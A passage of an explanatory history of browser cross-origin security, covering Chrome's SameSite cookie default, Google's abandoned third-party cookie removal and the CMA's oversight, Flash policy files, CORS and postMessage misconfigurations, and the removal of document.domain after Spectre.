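Chromium's *SameSite Updates* documents the change. In October 2019 developers turned it on for half the users of Chrome's early test versions. They had planned to include the more widely used beta version too, but delayed that by one release after business customers and others complained. The new default reached a small share of ordinary users in the week of February 17, 2020, and the share grew in March. On April 3 Google withdrew it, citing the COVID-19 pandemic. Some sites that people badly needed at the time had also broken unexpectedly. Google started again on July 14, and on August 11 it set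 the target to all users of current desktop and Android versions. Companies could keep the old behavior on the machines they managed, at first for a limited period of at least a year.

The two-minute allowance in the table exists to avoid breaking logins through sign-in services (Chromium Blog, 2020). A site may set a cookie and then send the user to another company's login page, which returns the user through a POST form. If the browser withholds the new cookie at that point, the login fails. The allowance also makes the forged transfer possible again for two minutes after the bank sets its cookie. Attackers could sometimes restart the two minutes themselves by making a sign-in service renew the site's cookie.

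Chromium's *SameSite Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* calls the allowance "purely a temporary solution". More than six years after the launch, the draft by Bingler and colleagues still permits it and still calls it temporary. Mozilla planned to copy it for Firefox because a Microsoft login would otherwise break, according to Mozilla's *Implement sameSite lax-by-default 2 minutes tolerance for unsafe methods*.

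Other browsers have been slower to change the default itself. Mozilla's developers opened a task for the change, *[meta] Enable sameSite=lax by default*, and said they might first watch how Chrome's rollout went. About four years later, nobody had been assigned to it. Chrome on the iPhone did not apply the new default either, because it ran on Apple's browser engine. Van Kesteren and Hofmann's draft keeps a separate category for cookies without the `SameSite` attribute, so a browser that follows it may still treat those cookies less strictly than `Lax` ones.

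### Google's plan to remove third-party cookies

The new default did not stop tracking, because an advertising company could mark its own cookies `SameSite=None`. To address tracking, Google separately announced in 2019 that it would remove third-party cookies from Chrome and develop replacements called the Privacy Sandbox, according to *The cookie doesn't crumble after all* (2025) by the law firm Clifford Chance. One replacement, Topics, was meant to let the browser share a few of the user's general interests with advertisers without identifying the user. Google at first expected to remove the cookies within two years, but postponed the date in 2021, 2022 and April 2024.

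The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating in 2021, and restated its concerns when it closed the case (CMA, 2025). Rival advertising companies and publishers relied on third-party cookies to recognize people across sites, and the CMA was concerned that Google could take this ability away while keeping its own ways to track users. Google would also move important parts of the advertising business into Chrome, where outsiders could not inspect them. If weaker competition made advertising more expensive, consumers would ultimately pay for it. The CMA also worried that Google might deny users a real say in how advertisers used their data.

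In February 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google that allowed it to remove the cookies under supervision. Google had to consult other companies and involve the CMA and the UK's data protection regulator in the design. It also agreed not to favor its own advertising business and to limit its use of personal data for advertising once the cookies were gone.

On July 22, 2024, Google dropped its plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome and proposed to ask every user whether to restrict them. The CMA responded that this still raised competition concerns. On April 22, 2025, Google dropped the prompt too and kept Chrome's existing settings. The CMA then proposed to end the commitments. All fifteen organizations that responded to its consultation objected, several because Google might change its plans again. The CMA released Google from the commitments anyway on October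 17, 2025, reasoning that the plan behind its concerns no longer existed and that it could open a new case if Google revived it. The same day, Google announced that it would retire Topics and several other replacements for third-party cookies.

The CMA did not explain in its decision why Google gave up, so it is unclear how much the regulator contributed. Supervision probably made the removal slower and riskier for Google. But the replacements were also weak. In tests that the CMA reviewed, publishers earned materially less with them than with third-party cookies, and fewer than 20% of sites had adopted one of the main tools. Google might have struggled to persuade publishers even without an investigation.

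### Why only one default changed

Sites that depended on the old behavior resisted both of Google's changes. Under the `SameSite` default, developers could restore the old behavior by adding a few words to each cookie, and advertising companies could do this without losing income. But with the removal of third-party cookies, their only alternative was a replacement that earned them less.

The new `Lax` default protected users much less from tracking than from CSRF because sites could opt out by choosing `None`. A bank has good reason to keep `Lax` for a cookie that allows transfers, since `None` would expose its own service. For the bank, choosing `None` is close to a true opt-in to that risk, although its customers share it. A tracking company that chooses `None` exposes the people whose reading it records. The default could therefore protect sites that had done nothing about CSRF, but companies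 that wanted to track users could opt out.

Apple and Mozilla restricted these cookies in Safari and Firefox even though businesses depended on them, and accepted that this broke some embedded services and reduced some publishers' advertising income. Chrome had far more users, so the same step by Google would have affected most of the advertising market, in which Google was a leading seller. There was a strong privacy argument for removing the cookies, since most people never chose to have their reading tracked. But the CMA also had a strong argument that removal could have left Google, the largest advertising company, with better information than its rivals.

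The two aims would have been much easier to reconcile in February 1997, when advertising networks were new, few businesses depended on third-party cookies, and neither main browser maker was a major advertising company. If Netscape and Microsoft had shipped the default in RFC 2109, advertisers would have had to build their business without cross-site tracking from the start.

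## Flash policy files, CORS and postMessage: sites letting each other in

Browsers let any page run another site's scripts, and for years they attached cookies to requests from any page, in both cases without permission from the site whose data could be exposed. Three other exceptions to the same-origin policy require that site's permission. Adobe's Flash plug-in checked for a file in which a site listed the other sites allowed to read its data. CORS (cross-origin resource sharing) does much the same for scripts, using headers, the lines of information sent with each web request and reply. postMessage lets a page send text to another site's page that is open in a frame or another window.

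### Flash policy files

By default, a Flash program could read data only from the site that served it. Grossman observed in *crossdomainxml statistics* (2006) that this rule protected users' data on other sites but hindered mash-ups. A mash-up could still relay data through its own server. But Lekies, Johns and Tighzert point out in *The State of the Cross-domain Nation* that such a server cannot reach pages inside a company's network, or pages that open only in the user's logged-in browser.

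Adobe's solution was a file called `crossdomain.xml`, which a site placed at the top level of its server. Suppose `photos.example` published this one:

```xml
<cross-domain-policy>
  <allow-access-from domain="partner.example" />
</cross-domain-policy>
```

When a Flash program from `partner.example` tried to fetch a page from `photos.example`, the plug-in first downloaded that site's policy file. The file listed `partner.example`, so the plug-in sent the request with the user's cookies and gave the program the reply. It blocked requests from programs from unlisted sites. An entry of `*.partner.example` allowed every subdomain of the partner, and a lone `*` allowed every site on the web. Silverlight, Microsoft's competing plug-in, had its own similar file and used Flash's if a site didn't have the Silverlight one.

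A lone asterisk is fine for a site that gives everyone the same data, such as a weather service. On a site where people log in, it lets a Flash program on any other page read whatever that page's visitors can read on the site. Lekies and colleagues found one on a photo-sharing site then among the thousand most popular in the world. They wrote a Flash program that could sit invisibly in any page, fetch the visitor's list of photos and make all the private ones public. A secret token in the site's forms would not have stopped this, because the program could fetch the form and copy the token. The site removed the asterisk after the researchers reported it.

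For their survey, published in 2011, the researchers requested the policy file from 1,093,127 domains, most of them from a ranking of the million most popular sites. They received 82,052 valid files, of which 31,011 (nearly 38%) allowed access from any site. Since many of those sites had nothing private to protect, the crawler also looked for a password field or a link to a login page, and found one on 15,060 of them, about 1.4% of all the domains. This test is indirect, because the researchers did not attack the sites, and some may have kept their private data on a separate host with a stricter file.

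Popular sites were more likely to have a policy file (70 of the top 100 did, against about 8% overall), but their files were no stricter. Jang, Venkataraman and colleagues (2011), in *Analyzing the Crossdomain Policies of Flash Applications*, also found that 12 of the top 100 allowed access from any site, as did about 6% of all the sites in their own survey.

Listing particular sites was safer, but it made a site depend on the security of every site it listed. One policy file named 980 domains. Ning, which hosted social networks, appeared in 1,188 different files. An attacker who put a Flash program on a listed host could use that host's access, as Grossman showed against YouTube in 2008. In a 2007 attack on Gmail, Billy Rios emailed a forged policy file as an attachment, which Gmail's server then delivered to the plug-in. Flash accepted policy files stored outside a server's top level, although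 by 2011 the main file had to permit this.

Some site owners probably did not understand what the asterisk meant. Ward (2009), in *How Bad Crossdomain Policies Expose Protected Data to Malicious Applications*, called the policy system "one of the most misunderstood aspects of web security". Others may have wanted to publish only part of a site but not known how. They could have moved the public data to its own subdomain, with its own policy file, but Lekies and colleagues found little documentation that explained this. Adobe ended support for Flash in December 2020, which also ended this exception to the same-origin policy.

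### How a CORS request works

CORS gave scripts a similar ability without a plug-in. *We Still Don't Have Secure Cross-Domain Requests* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) dates the first proposal to 2005 and the major browsers' support for CORS to 2009. Its designers wanted to replace JSONP.

Suppose the travel site `trips.example` wants to show users the flights they have booked with `airline.example`. A script on the travel site's page requests the bookings from the airline. The browser adds an `Origin` header with the origin of the page, which the script cannot change:

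```
GET /bookings HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
Origin: https://trips.example
Cookie: session=8f3a61c2
```

The airline's server decides whether pages from that origin may read the bookings. If so, it includes two headers in its reply:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Access-Control-Allow-Origin: https://trips.example
Access-Control-Allow-Credentials: true
```

The browser compares the origin in the first header with the origin of the page. If they match, it passes the reply to the script. Otherwise the script gets only an error. The second header matters because the request carried credentials, which are cookies or other proof of a login. The browser includes credentials only if the script's code specifies it, and then withholds the reply unless the server has explicitly allowed them. The ordinary rules for cookies also apply, so the airline must have marked its cookie `SameSite=None`, and a browser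 that blocks third-party cookies still won't send it.

A server can also send `Access-Control-Allow-Origin: *` to admit every origin. But if the request included credentials, the browser rejects a reply with an asterisk, even if the server also sent the header that allows credentials. A server using the asterisk can therefore share only what it would send to someone who is not logged in. This rule would have made the photo-sharing site's mistake harmless, because the browser would have blocked access to the private list.

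The browser makes this comparison after the server has acted on the request. PortSwigger's *Cross-origin resource sharing (CORS)* therefore warns that CORS does not protect a site against CSRF.

### Preflight requests

For some requests, the browser asks the server's permission before it sends anything that could do harm. If the travel site's script wants to delete a booking, the browser first sends a preflight request, which describes the real one:

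```
OPTIONS /bookings/17 HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
Origin: https://trips.example
Access-Control-Request-Method: DELETE
```

The browser sends the DELETE request only if the server first replies that it accepts that method from the page's origin. A server whose developers have never heard of CORS will not send the necessary headers, so the browser never sends the request.

Many requests skip the preflight. According to http.dev's *Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS)*, the method must be GET, HEAD or POST, and the script may set only a few harmless headers. If the request declares a content type, it must be one of the three that HTML forms can produce. A POST request that declares its content as JSON, for example, needs a preflight.

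These conditions follow from what pages could already send to servers before CORS. Van Kesteren (2024), a longtime editor of the standard, explained on its mailing list that the designers added preflights only for requests that a page could not already make. Any page could already submit a form to the airline, so the airline needed a defense against forged forms anyway, and a preflight for the same request from a script would have added delay without making the airline safer. But before CORS, no page on another site could send the airline a deletion request or JSON. The airline's developers might have relied on that, perhaps without realizing it, so CORS had to block such requests until the airline agreed to them.

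The principle allowed browser makers to add CORS without waiting for every developer to prepare their existing servers. It also left in place the old permission to send requests, along with the CSRF attacks that depend on it. The designers had to know exactly what forms could do, which proved difficult.

Chen and colleagues tested five major browsers and found several ways for a script to send requests that a form could not, without a preflight. The Chinese retailer JD.com had protected every form in its account pages against CSRF except the one for uploading a profile picture. That gap had been harmless, because a hostile page's form cannot attach a file unless the user picks one. But a script could compose a request that looked just like an upload, and the researchers used one to change the picture.

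Scripts could also send arbitrary bytes, whereas browsers encode form contents in fixed ways. The researchers used a public web page to create new files on a Mac file server inside their own protected network. The server skipped the parts of the request it didn't recognize and executed the rest.

Another attack used the length of headers. Browsers let scripts send headers of at least 16 megabytes, but web servers reject requests whose headers exceed a much lower limit. An attacker's page could pad a request to just below that limit, so that the server would reject it if the browser added a cookie from an earlier visit. The attacker could not see the rejection, but could often infer it from how quickly the reply came, and so learn whether the visitor had been to the website of a particular hospital or political candidate.

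Chen and colleagues wanted browsers to send a preflight before every cross-origin request in which a script can choose the headers and contents. The standard's maintainers declined because this might break existing sites. Instead, they prohibited certain characters in the headers, limited the headers' length and blocked the network ports that Apple's file servers use. Van Kesteren agrees that the designers had "inadvertently" widened the range of requests, and says that they later tightened it as far as security teams thought necessary.

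Chrome also broke the principle when it introduced a function for sending small reports to a server. For a time, this function could send JSON to other origins without a preflight. Many sites accepted commands only as JSON and relied on the preflight to block forged requests, so they lost their protection against CSRF through no fault of their developers, who might never have used the function.

### A server that echoes any origin

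The header that lets another origin in can name only one origin. If the airline has three partners, its server cannot list them all and has to check the `Origin` header of each request to decide how to reply. Chen and colleagues trace this limit to 2009, when some browser makers shipped an early version of CORS while its design was still under discussion. The 2010 draft allowed a list of origins, but no browser adopted that part, partly because older browser versions would not have supported it.

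A correct program compares the origin with the three partners' origins and sends the header only if it finds an exact match. It is easier to copy the origin from the request into the reply:

```js
// Unsafe: admits every site
reply.setHeader("Access-Control-Allow-Origin", request.headers.origin);
reply.setHeader("Access-Control-Allow-Credentials", "true");
```

This passes any test in which a partner tries to read its data. But when a logged-in customer of the airline visits `https://evil.example`, a script on that page can request the bookings with the customer's credentials. The browser correctly adds `Origin: https://evil.example`, and the server copies that origin into its reply. Because the permitted origin matches the page's origin, the browser gives the customer's bookings to the attacker's script. If the server treats all its pages this way, the script can also fetch the form for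 changing a booking, copy the secret token from it and submit the form.

Echoing also defeats the rule against combining an asterisk with credentials. Each reply names a single origin, so the browser cannot detect that the server allows every origin.

Chrome's `SameSite` default, introduced in 2020, now blocks this attack on many sites. But a site that shares its users' data with partners on other domains has to opt out of that default, so the sites with the most reason to combine CORS with credentials benefit least from it.

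Some developers got the unsafe behavior from a package they installed. Chen and colleagues examined 11 popular packages that add CORS to a web server, and 8 of them echoed the requesting site's origin when a developer configured both an asterisk and credentials. Browsers reject that combination, so echoing the origin bypassed the protection. After the researchers reported this, the maintainers of Tomcat, Yii and Go-CORS changed their packages. ASP.NET's maintainers postponed the fix to version 3.0 because it would break existing applications.

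### How often sites get CORS wrong

To find such mistakes on real sites, Chen and colleagues used a database of past address lookups to collect 97,199,966 subdomains of the 50,000 most popular sites. They sent each subdomain requests with different false origins and recorded which origins it accepted. Only 481,589 of the subdomains used CORS. The table shows the most common mistakes on those subdomains. The last column counts each registrable domain once, however many of its subdomains had the mistake.

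| What the server accepts | Subdomains | Share of subdomains with CORS | Share of registrable domains with CORS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any subdomain of its own site | 84,327 | 17.5% | 4.5% |
| The unencrypted version of its own encrypted site | 61,347 | 12.7% | 4.7% |
| Any origin that ends with the right name | 32,575 | 6.8% | 1.7% |
| Any origin at all (echoing) | 15,902 | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| The origin `null` | 3,991 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
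| Any origin that begins with the right name | 1,876 | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| At least one mistake, including some rarer ones | 132,476 | 27.5% | 13.2% |

A server that checks only the end of the requesting site's domain name will accept both `example.com` and `attackexample.com`, which anyone can register. Browsers send `null` as the origin of certain pages, such as files opened from the user's disk. An attacker can make the browser send `null` by putting a page in a restricted frame.

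The overall figure of 27.5% includes mistakes of very different severity. In the two most common cases, an attacker needs another weakness to exploit the mistake. FedEx's encrypted site accepted requests from its unencrypted version, so an attacker who controlled the victim's network connection could read home addresses and credit card details. The Russian email service mail.ru accepted requests from any of its own subdomains, and the researchers got in through an XSS flaw on one of them. By their count, 10.4% of subdomains accepted requests from a site that an attacker could simply own. Even that figure is an upper limit on the harm, because they judged each server by its headers without considering whether it held anything private.

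Counting subdomains also gives a lot of weight to companies that repeat one setting on thousands of hosts. Among registrable domains, echoing was the most common mistake, with 1,887 cases. The affected hosts included some belonging to Microsoft and the Nasdaq stock exchange. Nasdaq fixed the problem and sent the researchers a $100 gift card.

*You Get What You Sample* (Zhang, Yang and Pellegrino, 2026) surveyed only one of these problems, servers that send the asterisk together with permission for credentials. It found this on 2,894 of the 500,000 most popular domains, and on 69,546 (0.28%) of 24.8 million hosts in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The paper counts this as a security problem, but browsers reject the combination, so the figures mainly show that many developers still misunderstand the rule. The survey did not test whether servers echo the origin, which is the more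 dangerous mistake.

### postMessage and its eavesdropping flaw

CORS lets a page read data from another site's server, but sometimes two pages need to communicate inside the browser, for example when a site displays another company's map in a frame. Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, in *Securing Frame Communication in Browsers*, describe a choice the review site Yelp faced. Google offered its maps either in a frame, which the same-origin policy isolated from Yelp's page, or as a script. Yelp wanted to mark each restaurant on the map and show its review when a user clicked the marker, which required the script. Google's code could then change Yelp's reviews and read its customers' information.

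Some developers passed messages between frames by changing the part of a frame's address after the `#` sign, which does not reload the page. But the receiving page could not tell who had sent a message. Microsoft and IBM each designed a procedure for identifying the sender, and Barth and colleagues broke both.

The postMessage function was designed for this purpose. In the following example, a review site at `reviews.example` asks a map in a frame to show an address:

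```js
// On the review site's page
mapFrame.postMessage("12 Main Street", "https://maps.example");

// Inside the map's frame
window.addEventListener("message", function (event) {
  if (event.origin !== "https://reviews.example") return;
  showAddress(event.data);
});
```

When a message arrives, the browser calls the function inside the map's frame with the message's text and the sender's origin, which the sender cannot fake. The browser delivers messages from every origin, and only the line that begins with `if` rejects the unwanted ones. The map works just as well without that line, so a developer who leaves it out may not notice.

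In the first version of postMessage, the sender specified only the frame, not the origin, that should receive the message. Browsers also let a page change the address of any frame nested inside it. An attacker's page could load the review site in a frame, with the map in another frame inside it. Just before the review site sent its message, the attacker could replace the map with a page from `attacker.example`. The browser would then deliver the message to the attacker's page, because that page was now in the frame the review site had specified.

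Barth and colleagues proposed the second argument in the example, `"https://maps.example"`. The browser compares it with the origin of the page in the frame when the message is delivered, and discards the message if they differ. A sender can still write `"*"` to allow any recipient. Barth and colleagues wrote the change for Firefox and Safari themselves, and the group writing the new HTML standard accepted it in 2008. Firefox 3, Safari and Internet Explorer 8 included it. The function was still new to most browsers, so few sites depended on the old form.

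### Missing origin checks on the top 10,000 sites

Developers still had to check incoming messages themselves. To see how well developers did this, Son and Shmatikov's *The Postman Always Rings Twice* (2013) examined the front pages of the 10,000 most popular sites, using a modified Chrome browser that recorded the code of every message receiver. The researchers loaded each page in a frame inside a simulated attacker's page, sent it messages, and analyzed how the receivers handled them.

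| | Distinct receivers | Hosts that use them |
|---|---|---|
| All receivers | 136 | 2,245 |
| No origin check | 65 | 1,585 |
| Incorrect origin check | 14 | 261 |
| Exploitable | 13 | 84 |

A receiver counted as exploitable if an attacker could use it to run a script in the page, or to read or change the site's cookies or other stored data. Although 1,712 hosts had at least one receiver with a missing or incorrect check, few were exploitable because most of these receivers did nothing that dangerous. Some only changed the size of a window, for example. The researchers examined only front pages and did not click on anything, so they may have missed some receivers.

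One of the incorrect checks came from jumptime.com, a company that measured how much money each part of a web page earned. Its receiver accepted any origin that ended in `jumptime.com`, so it also accepted `eviljumptime.com`. It then ran the script at whatever address the message contained. The code was on 20 of the hosts, including People magazine's. Son and Shmatikov used it to replace People's front page, in their own browser, with a call for papers for an academic conference. Chen and colleagues found the same matching error in CORS settings five years later.

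Many site owners did not know that their pages contained such code. The 2,245 hosts had only 136 distinct receivers among them because most came from outside companies whose scripts the sites had included. Those companies had some excuse for leaving out the check, since a script that runs on hundreds of sites cannot easily list them all. Son and Shmatikov suggested that the two sides share a random token for each visit, which works without such a list. They also proposed extending Content Security Policy so that a site could tell the browser whose messages to accept, and they built this into Firefox with 54 lines of code.

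Better instructions might not have been enough, because developers already had some. The security guidelines for Firefox OS, Mozilla's phone system, covered postMessage prominently, yet *A First Look at Firefox OS Security* (2014) found that 56 of 83 apps with receivers did not check the sender's origin. Large companies made mistakes too. *The Emperor's New APIs*, by Hanna, Shin and colleagues, studied how Facebook Connect and Google Friend Connect, two services that linked other sites to a user's social network, used postMessage. It found incomplete origin checks and random tokens that an attacker could guess.

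### Who makes the decision and who makes the check

| | Flash policy file | CORS | postMessage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits other sites | The site that holds the data | The site that holds the data | The page that receives the message |
| Where the permission is | One file on the server | Headers in each reply | Code in each receiver |
| What compares the origins | The plug-in | The browser, and often the server's own code too | The receiver's own code |
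| Typical mistake | An asterisk on a site with logins | Echoing or loose matching | No check |

Requiring sites to opt in protected those that didn't. Chen and colleagues found insecure CORS settings on only about 0.14% of the subdomains they tested, because over 99% did not use CORS. CSRF, by contrast, threatened every site with a login until its developers added a defense. Many of the tested subdomains probably had no private data, so the comparison slightly favors CORS, but the difference in defaults remains.

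Sites that opted in often made mistakes that browser makers could do little about. CORS prohibited the asterisk that had exposed so many users through Flash, but developers then got the same result with server code that a browser cannot inspect. A few browser makers were able to stop eavesdropping on every message with a named recipient through a single fix. But to get the origin checks fixed, Chen and colleagues had to write to the affected websites, and the people who wrote the standard agreed that those sites should fix their own settings. Policies that sites write for browser agents would also depend on many developers getting the details right.

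The party at risk was also not always the one that opted in. An attacker would read the bookings of the airline's customers, who have no say in its CORS settings. People magazine did choose to include jumptime.com's script, but it probably did not choose to accept messages from strangers.

Defenders of CORS can reply that it replaced something worse. JSONP made the travel site run whatever program the airline's server returned, whereas CORS gives it text that it can check before using. The airline also benefits, because the `Origin` header identifies the requesting site far more reliably than the Referer header that JSONP services had to use. If the airline's server echoes every origin, any page can read its customers' bookings, just as any page could through an unprotected JSONP service. The CORS mistake can expose more if the server echoes origins for the whole site, since JSONP exposed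 only the data that the service wrapped in a script.

The same reply works for postMessage. Yelp could have kept Google's map in a frame and sent it messages, without giving Google's code any power over its reviews. Barth, Jackson and Li (2009) found in *Attacks on JavaScript Mashup Communication* that other methods mash-ups used to communicate often let one side take complete control of the other. They recommended building a safer method on top of postMessage, with strict limits on what the two sides could exchange.

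This defense assumes that sites would have shared data anyway. That is very likely for mash-ups, given how quickly Yahoo and others adopted JSONP in 2005. It is less clear for sites that began sharing only after CORS made it easy, and their use of CORS should be compared with sharing nothing.

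## document.domain, Spectre and the return to stricter isolation

Long before CORS and postMessage, `document.domain` let two subdomains of one site share everything by declaring themselves a single origin. Netscape added it in Navigator 3.0 for large sites spread over several servers. Chrome turned it off by default in 2023 although some sites still depended on it, and few of the web's old exceptions have been shut off like this. Chrome did so largely because researchers had shown in 2018 that a web page could exploit the processor's design to read data that the same-origin policy should have protected.

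### How two subdomains became one origin

Google gives the example of a page at `https://parent.example.com` that shows a video player from `https://video.example.com` in a frame. The host names differ, so by default neither page's scripts can read the other page. But both pages can run this line:

```js
document.domain = "example.com";
```

If two pages on different subdomains of a site both set document.domain to their shared parent domain, the browser treats them as one origin, and a script on either page can read and change anything on the other. Setting it on only one page gives no new access. Developers used it, for example, to start videos automatically in a player on another subdomain or to run one customer-support chat across several subdomains.

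The line names a domain rather than a particular partner, so any other page under `example.com` can run it too. Suppose the staff in Barth's university example set `document.domain` to `example.edu` on the grades server so that its pages could work with the library's. A student's page at `example.edu` could then run the same line and open the grades page in a frame. If a logged-in teacher visited the student's page, the student's script could read and change the grades. An outsider could do the same through an XSS flaw on any university subdomain, however minor.

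Microsoft describes the same danger on hosting services that give each customer a subdomain. It also affects services that put each customer on a different port, because `document.domain` ignores the port.

Pages still commonly set `document.domain` two decades after Netscape introduced it. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) reports that pages changed their origin this way in up to 13.4% of page loads.

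### How a page can read memory with Spectre

Google's security research team, Project Zero, disclosed Spectre and a related attack called Meltdown in January 2018. Google (2018) explains that these attacks use a feature of most processors called speculative execution. Fetching a value from main memory takes a processor a long time compared with a calculation. Instead of waiting, it guesses what the program will do next and works ahead, and if the guess was wrong, it discards the results. But the discarded work leaves traces. This is a simplified version of the code that an attacker's script might run:

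```js
if (i < list.length) {
  x = probe[list[i] * 4096];
}
```

Here `list` holds ten bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, and `probe` is a large array. The script first runs the code many times with a valid position `i`, so that the processor comes to predict that the check will succeed. Then the script chooses an `i` far beyond the end of the list. While the processor waits for the list's length, it predicts that the check will succeed again and starts on the next line. It reads the byte at that position in memory, say 83, and uses it to fetch entry 83 × 4096 of `probe`. When the length arrives, the check fails and the processor discards the result, so `x` never receives a value.

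But the fetched entry remains in the cache, a small store of recently used data that the processor can read very quickly. The script times how long it takes to read each of the 256 entries the processor might have fetched. The entry for 83 loads fastest, so the secret byte was 83. By repeating this, the script can copy memory one byte at a time.

This kind of attack lets a script read the memory of the process it runs in. A process is a running program whose memory the operating system keeps separate from that of other processes. Browsers already used several processes in 2018, but they often put pages from different sites in the same one. An attacker's page could therefore show another site in a frame and bring that site's data into memory that the attacker's script could read.

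Braun's *Origins, Sites and other Terminologies* points out that Spectre could expose even an image from another site. The same-origin policy had always let a page display such an image without reading its data, and browser checks enforced this distinction. The checks still worked, but a script could now get the data without going through them.

Browser makers could not repair Spectre like an ordinary bug, because the cause was in the hardware. They first gave scripts less precise clocks, which made the timing harder to measure. The Hacker News (2021) called these measures a "band-aid" and quoted Mozilla's Anny Gakhokidze, who considered separate processes the only way to get the necessary protection.

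### A process for each site

Google was working on separate processes before anyone there knew of Spectre. The original purpose was to contain attackers who take over a process by exploiting a bug in the code that draws web pages. This concern was realistic, since Chromium's *Site Isolation* counts between 5 and 15 potentially exploitable bugs of this kind in each of five consecutive Chrome versions.

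Under Site Isolation, each process handles pages from only one site. If a newspaper's page shows another site's advertisement in a frame, the frame runs in a different process. A central browser process with more privileges coordinates the two and passes messages between them. Chrome's code had depended from the start on all of a page's frames being in one process, and Reis and colleagues needed almost 450,000 lines of code for the new design.

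Separate processes would give little protection if an attacker's page could still pull private data into its own process. A page can request any file as an image. If the file is a list of bank payments, no picture appears, but the payments still enter the process's memory. Chrome therefore withholds HTML, XML and JSON files from other sites' pages unless the server allows access through CORS. It must first confirm each file's type, because some servers label scripts as HTML, and blocking those would break working pages.

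Companies could turn on Site Isolation starting with Chrome 63, and Google enabled it for desktop users in Chrome 67, about half a year after disclosing Spectre. According to Reis and colleagues, it increased Chrome's memory use by 9–13% and slowed page loading by less than 2.25%. On Android, Chrome isolates sites only on devices with at least 2 GB of memory. It isolates mainly the sites that users log in to, which increases memory use by 3–5%. Mozilla began rolling out its own version for Firefox in 2021.

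Site Isolation changed how the browser enforced the same-origin policy but hardly changed the policy itself, so few website owners had to do anything. Most of the extra work fell to Google's engineers and users' computers. This probably explains why Google could introduce it so much faster than Chrome's new cookie rules, which broke sites until their developers acted.

The protection has gaps. Chrome can't withhold images and scripts from other sites in the same way, because pages are entitled to use them. Chrome on the iPhone has no Site Isolation, and neither does the component that displays web pages inside Android apps. New features can also introduce flaws. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-8568* (2026) records one in Chrome's AI code that let an attacker who had already taken over a page's process bypass Site Isolation. (Chrome separately limits which origins its AI agent can reach, as Roesner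 and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, describe.)

### Why document.domain stood in the way

The largest gap in Site Isolation on desktop computers was that it separated sites but not the origins within them. The student's page and the grades server belong to the same site, so they could still share a process. Google wanted to separate origins too, but `document.domain` prevented this.

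Two pages that can directly access each other's objects have to be in the same process. Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation* explains that otherwise both could change the same object at once, or each could wait forever for the other. A page might set `document.domain` at any time after it loaded, so Chrome had to keep all of a site's subdomains in the same process.

Before Spectre, `document.domain` endangered only the pages that used it, but afterward its availability weakened every site with more than one subdomain, including the great majority that never used it. A page could use a header to request a process for its own origin, but most developers had never heard of the header.

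### How Google removed it

In October 2020, West, who had helped propose the `SameSite` attribute for cookies, suggested removing `document.domain` in stages. Browsers would first turn it off by default and let sites opt in. Later they would restrict the opt-in, for instance to settings that a company's administrators control, and finally remove the feature.

Vogelheim (2021), in *Intent to Ship*, made the formal proposal for Chrome. Developers would see warnings in Chrome 98, and three versions later the setting would stop working by default. The group that approves changes to Chrome's web features found this too quick. It asked for about six months of warnings, direct contact with the sites that used the feature most, and a second review before the change itself. The plan then slipped several more times:

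| Date | What Google did | Version planned for the change |
|---|---|---|
| December 14, 2021 | Proposed the change | Chrome 101 |
| February 4, 2022 | Announced warnings from Chrome 100 | Chrome 106 |
| July 25, 2022 | Gave site owners more time | Chrome 109 |
| January 20, 2023 | Postponed the change again | Chrome 112 |
| April 7, 2023 | Found a problem before release and suspended the change | None |
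| May 30, 2023 | Set a new date | Chrome 115 |

Google introduced the change gradually from Chrome 115, which was due for general release on July 12, 2023. Since then, setting `document.domain` has normally had no effect, and the page continues to run.

Some of the delay came from companies with a lot of old software. Meta told Google that it relied on `document.domain` in many places and had trouble finding them all. A warning when a page set the value did not help much, because many pages set it but never used the access it allowed. At Meta's request, Google added a second warning in Chrome 101 that appeared only when a page used that access to reach into another page. Salesforce also began searching its own code.

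Google had trouble estimating how many pages would break. Vogelheim's proposal put the share of page views that relied on `document.domain` at 0.05%. In October 2022, Vogelheim gave the figure for November 2021 as about 0.5%, ten times as high, without explaining the difference. By September 2022, the share had fallen to about 0.25%. Part of that fall may be artificial, because the later figure came from a new counter that excluded sites that had explicitly chosen to keep the old behavior.

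Usage counts also overstated how much would break without `document.domain`. One large media site had adopted a newer method of starting its videos but kept the old one, so it was still counted although it would work with the feature off. Vogelheim therefore opened the nine sites that accounted for about half of the remaining use, with the feature on and off. Seven seemed to work the same, one lost some decorative advertisements, and one was clearly missing content. In a further sample of 50 sites, three had visible problems.

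Vogelheim estimated from that sample that the change would visibly affect about 0.015% of page views. The estimate is rough because it rests on three faulty sites, two of which were versions of the same site for different countries. Yoav Weiss, one of the reviewers, replied that 0.015% was still about five times what they were usually comfortable with. They agreed to try the change on half the users of Chrome's test versions first.

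A site can keep using `document.domain` if it sends this header with every page that needs it:

```
Origin-Agent-Cluster: ?0
```

Companies can also restore the old behavior on the computers they manage. Vogelheim had no plan to withdraw the header, so Google has completed only the first of West's stages. Still, the exception is now opt-in. A site that sends the header accepts weaker isolation for its own pages, and the exception no longer weakens isolation for sites that do nothing.

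Some services did break. Citrix, which sells software that distributes web traffic between servers, published *document.domain deprecation on Chrome 115* to help customers restore them by adding the header. Microsoft made the same change in Edge 119. Mozilla opened a task to do so in Firefox, *Deprecate document.domain*, but about two years later it was still open and unassigned.

Google succeeded here but failed to remove third-party cookies from Chrome. One difference is that postMessage could already do most of what `document.domain` did. When Vogelheim asked some of the largest users what they would lose, they named nothing in particular. The remaining use was also concentrated on a few sites that Google could contact, and no industry's income depended on it.

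The main security benefit, a separate process for each origin, has been slower to arrive. Chromium still lists it as an option, not the default. Developers ran experiments in 2025 to learn how much memory a device needs for it, according to Chromium's *Quarterly Updates*. The change has made such processes possible without breaking more sites, and it protects pages from the old attack through a weak subdomain. But for most users, a site's subdomains can still share a process.

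### SharedArrayBuffer in return for isolation

Web developers also lost a useful new feature because of Spectre: `SharedArrayBuffer`, a block of memory that several parts of a web program can use at the same time. A video editor, for instance, can use it to divide a task among the processor's cores.

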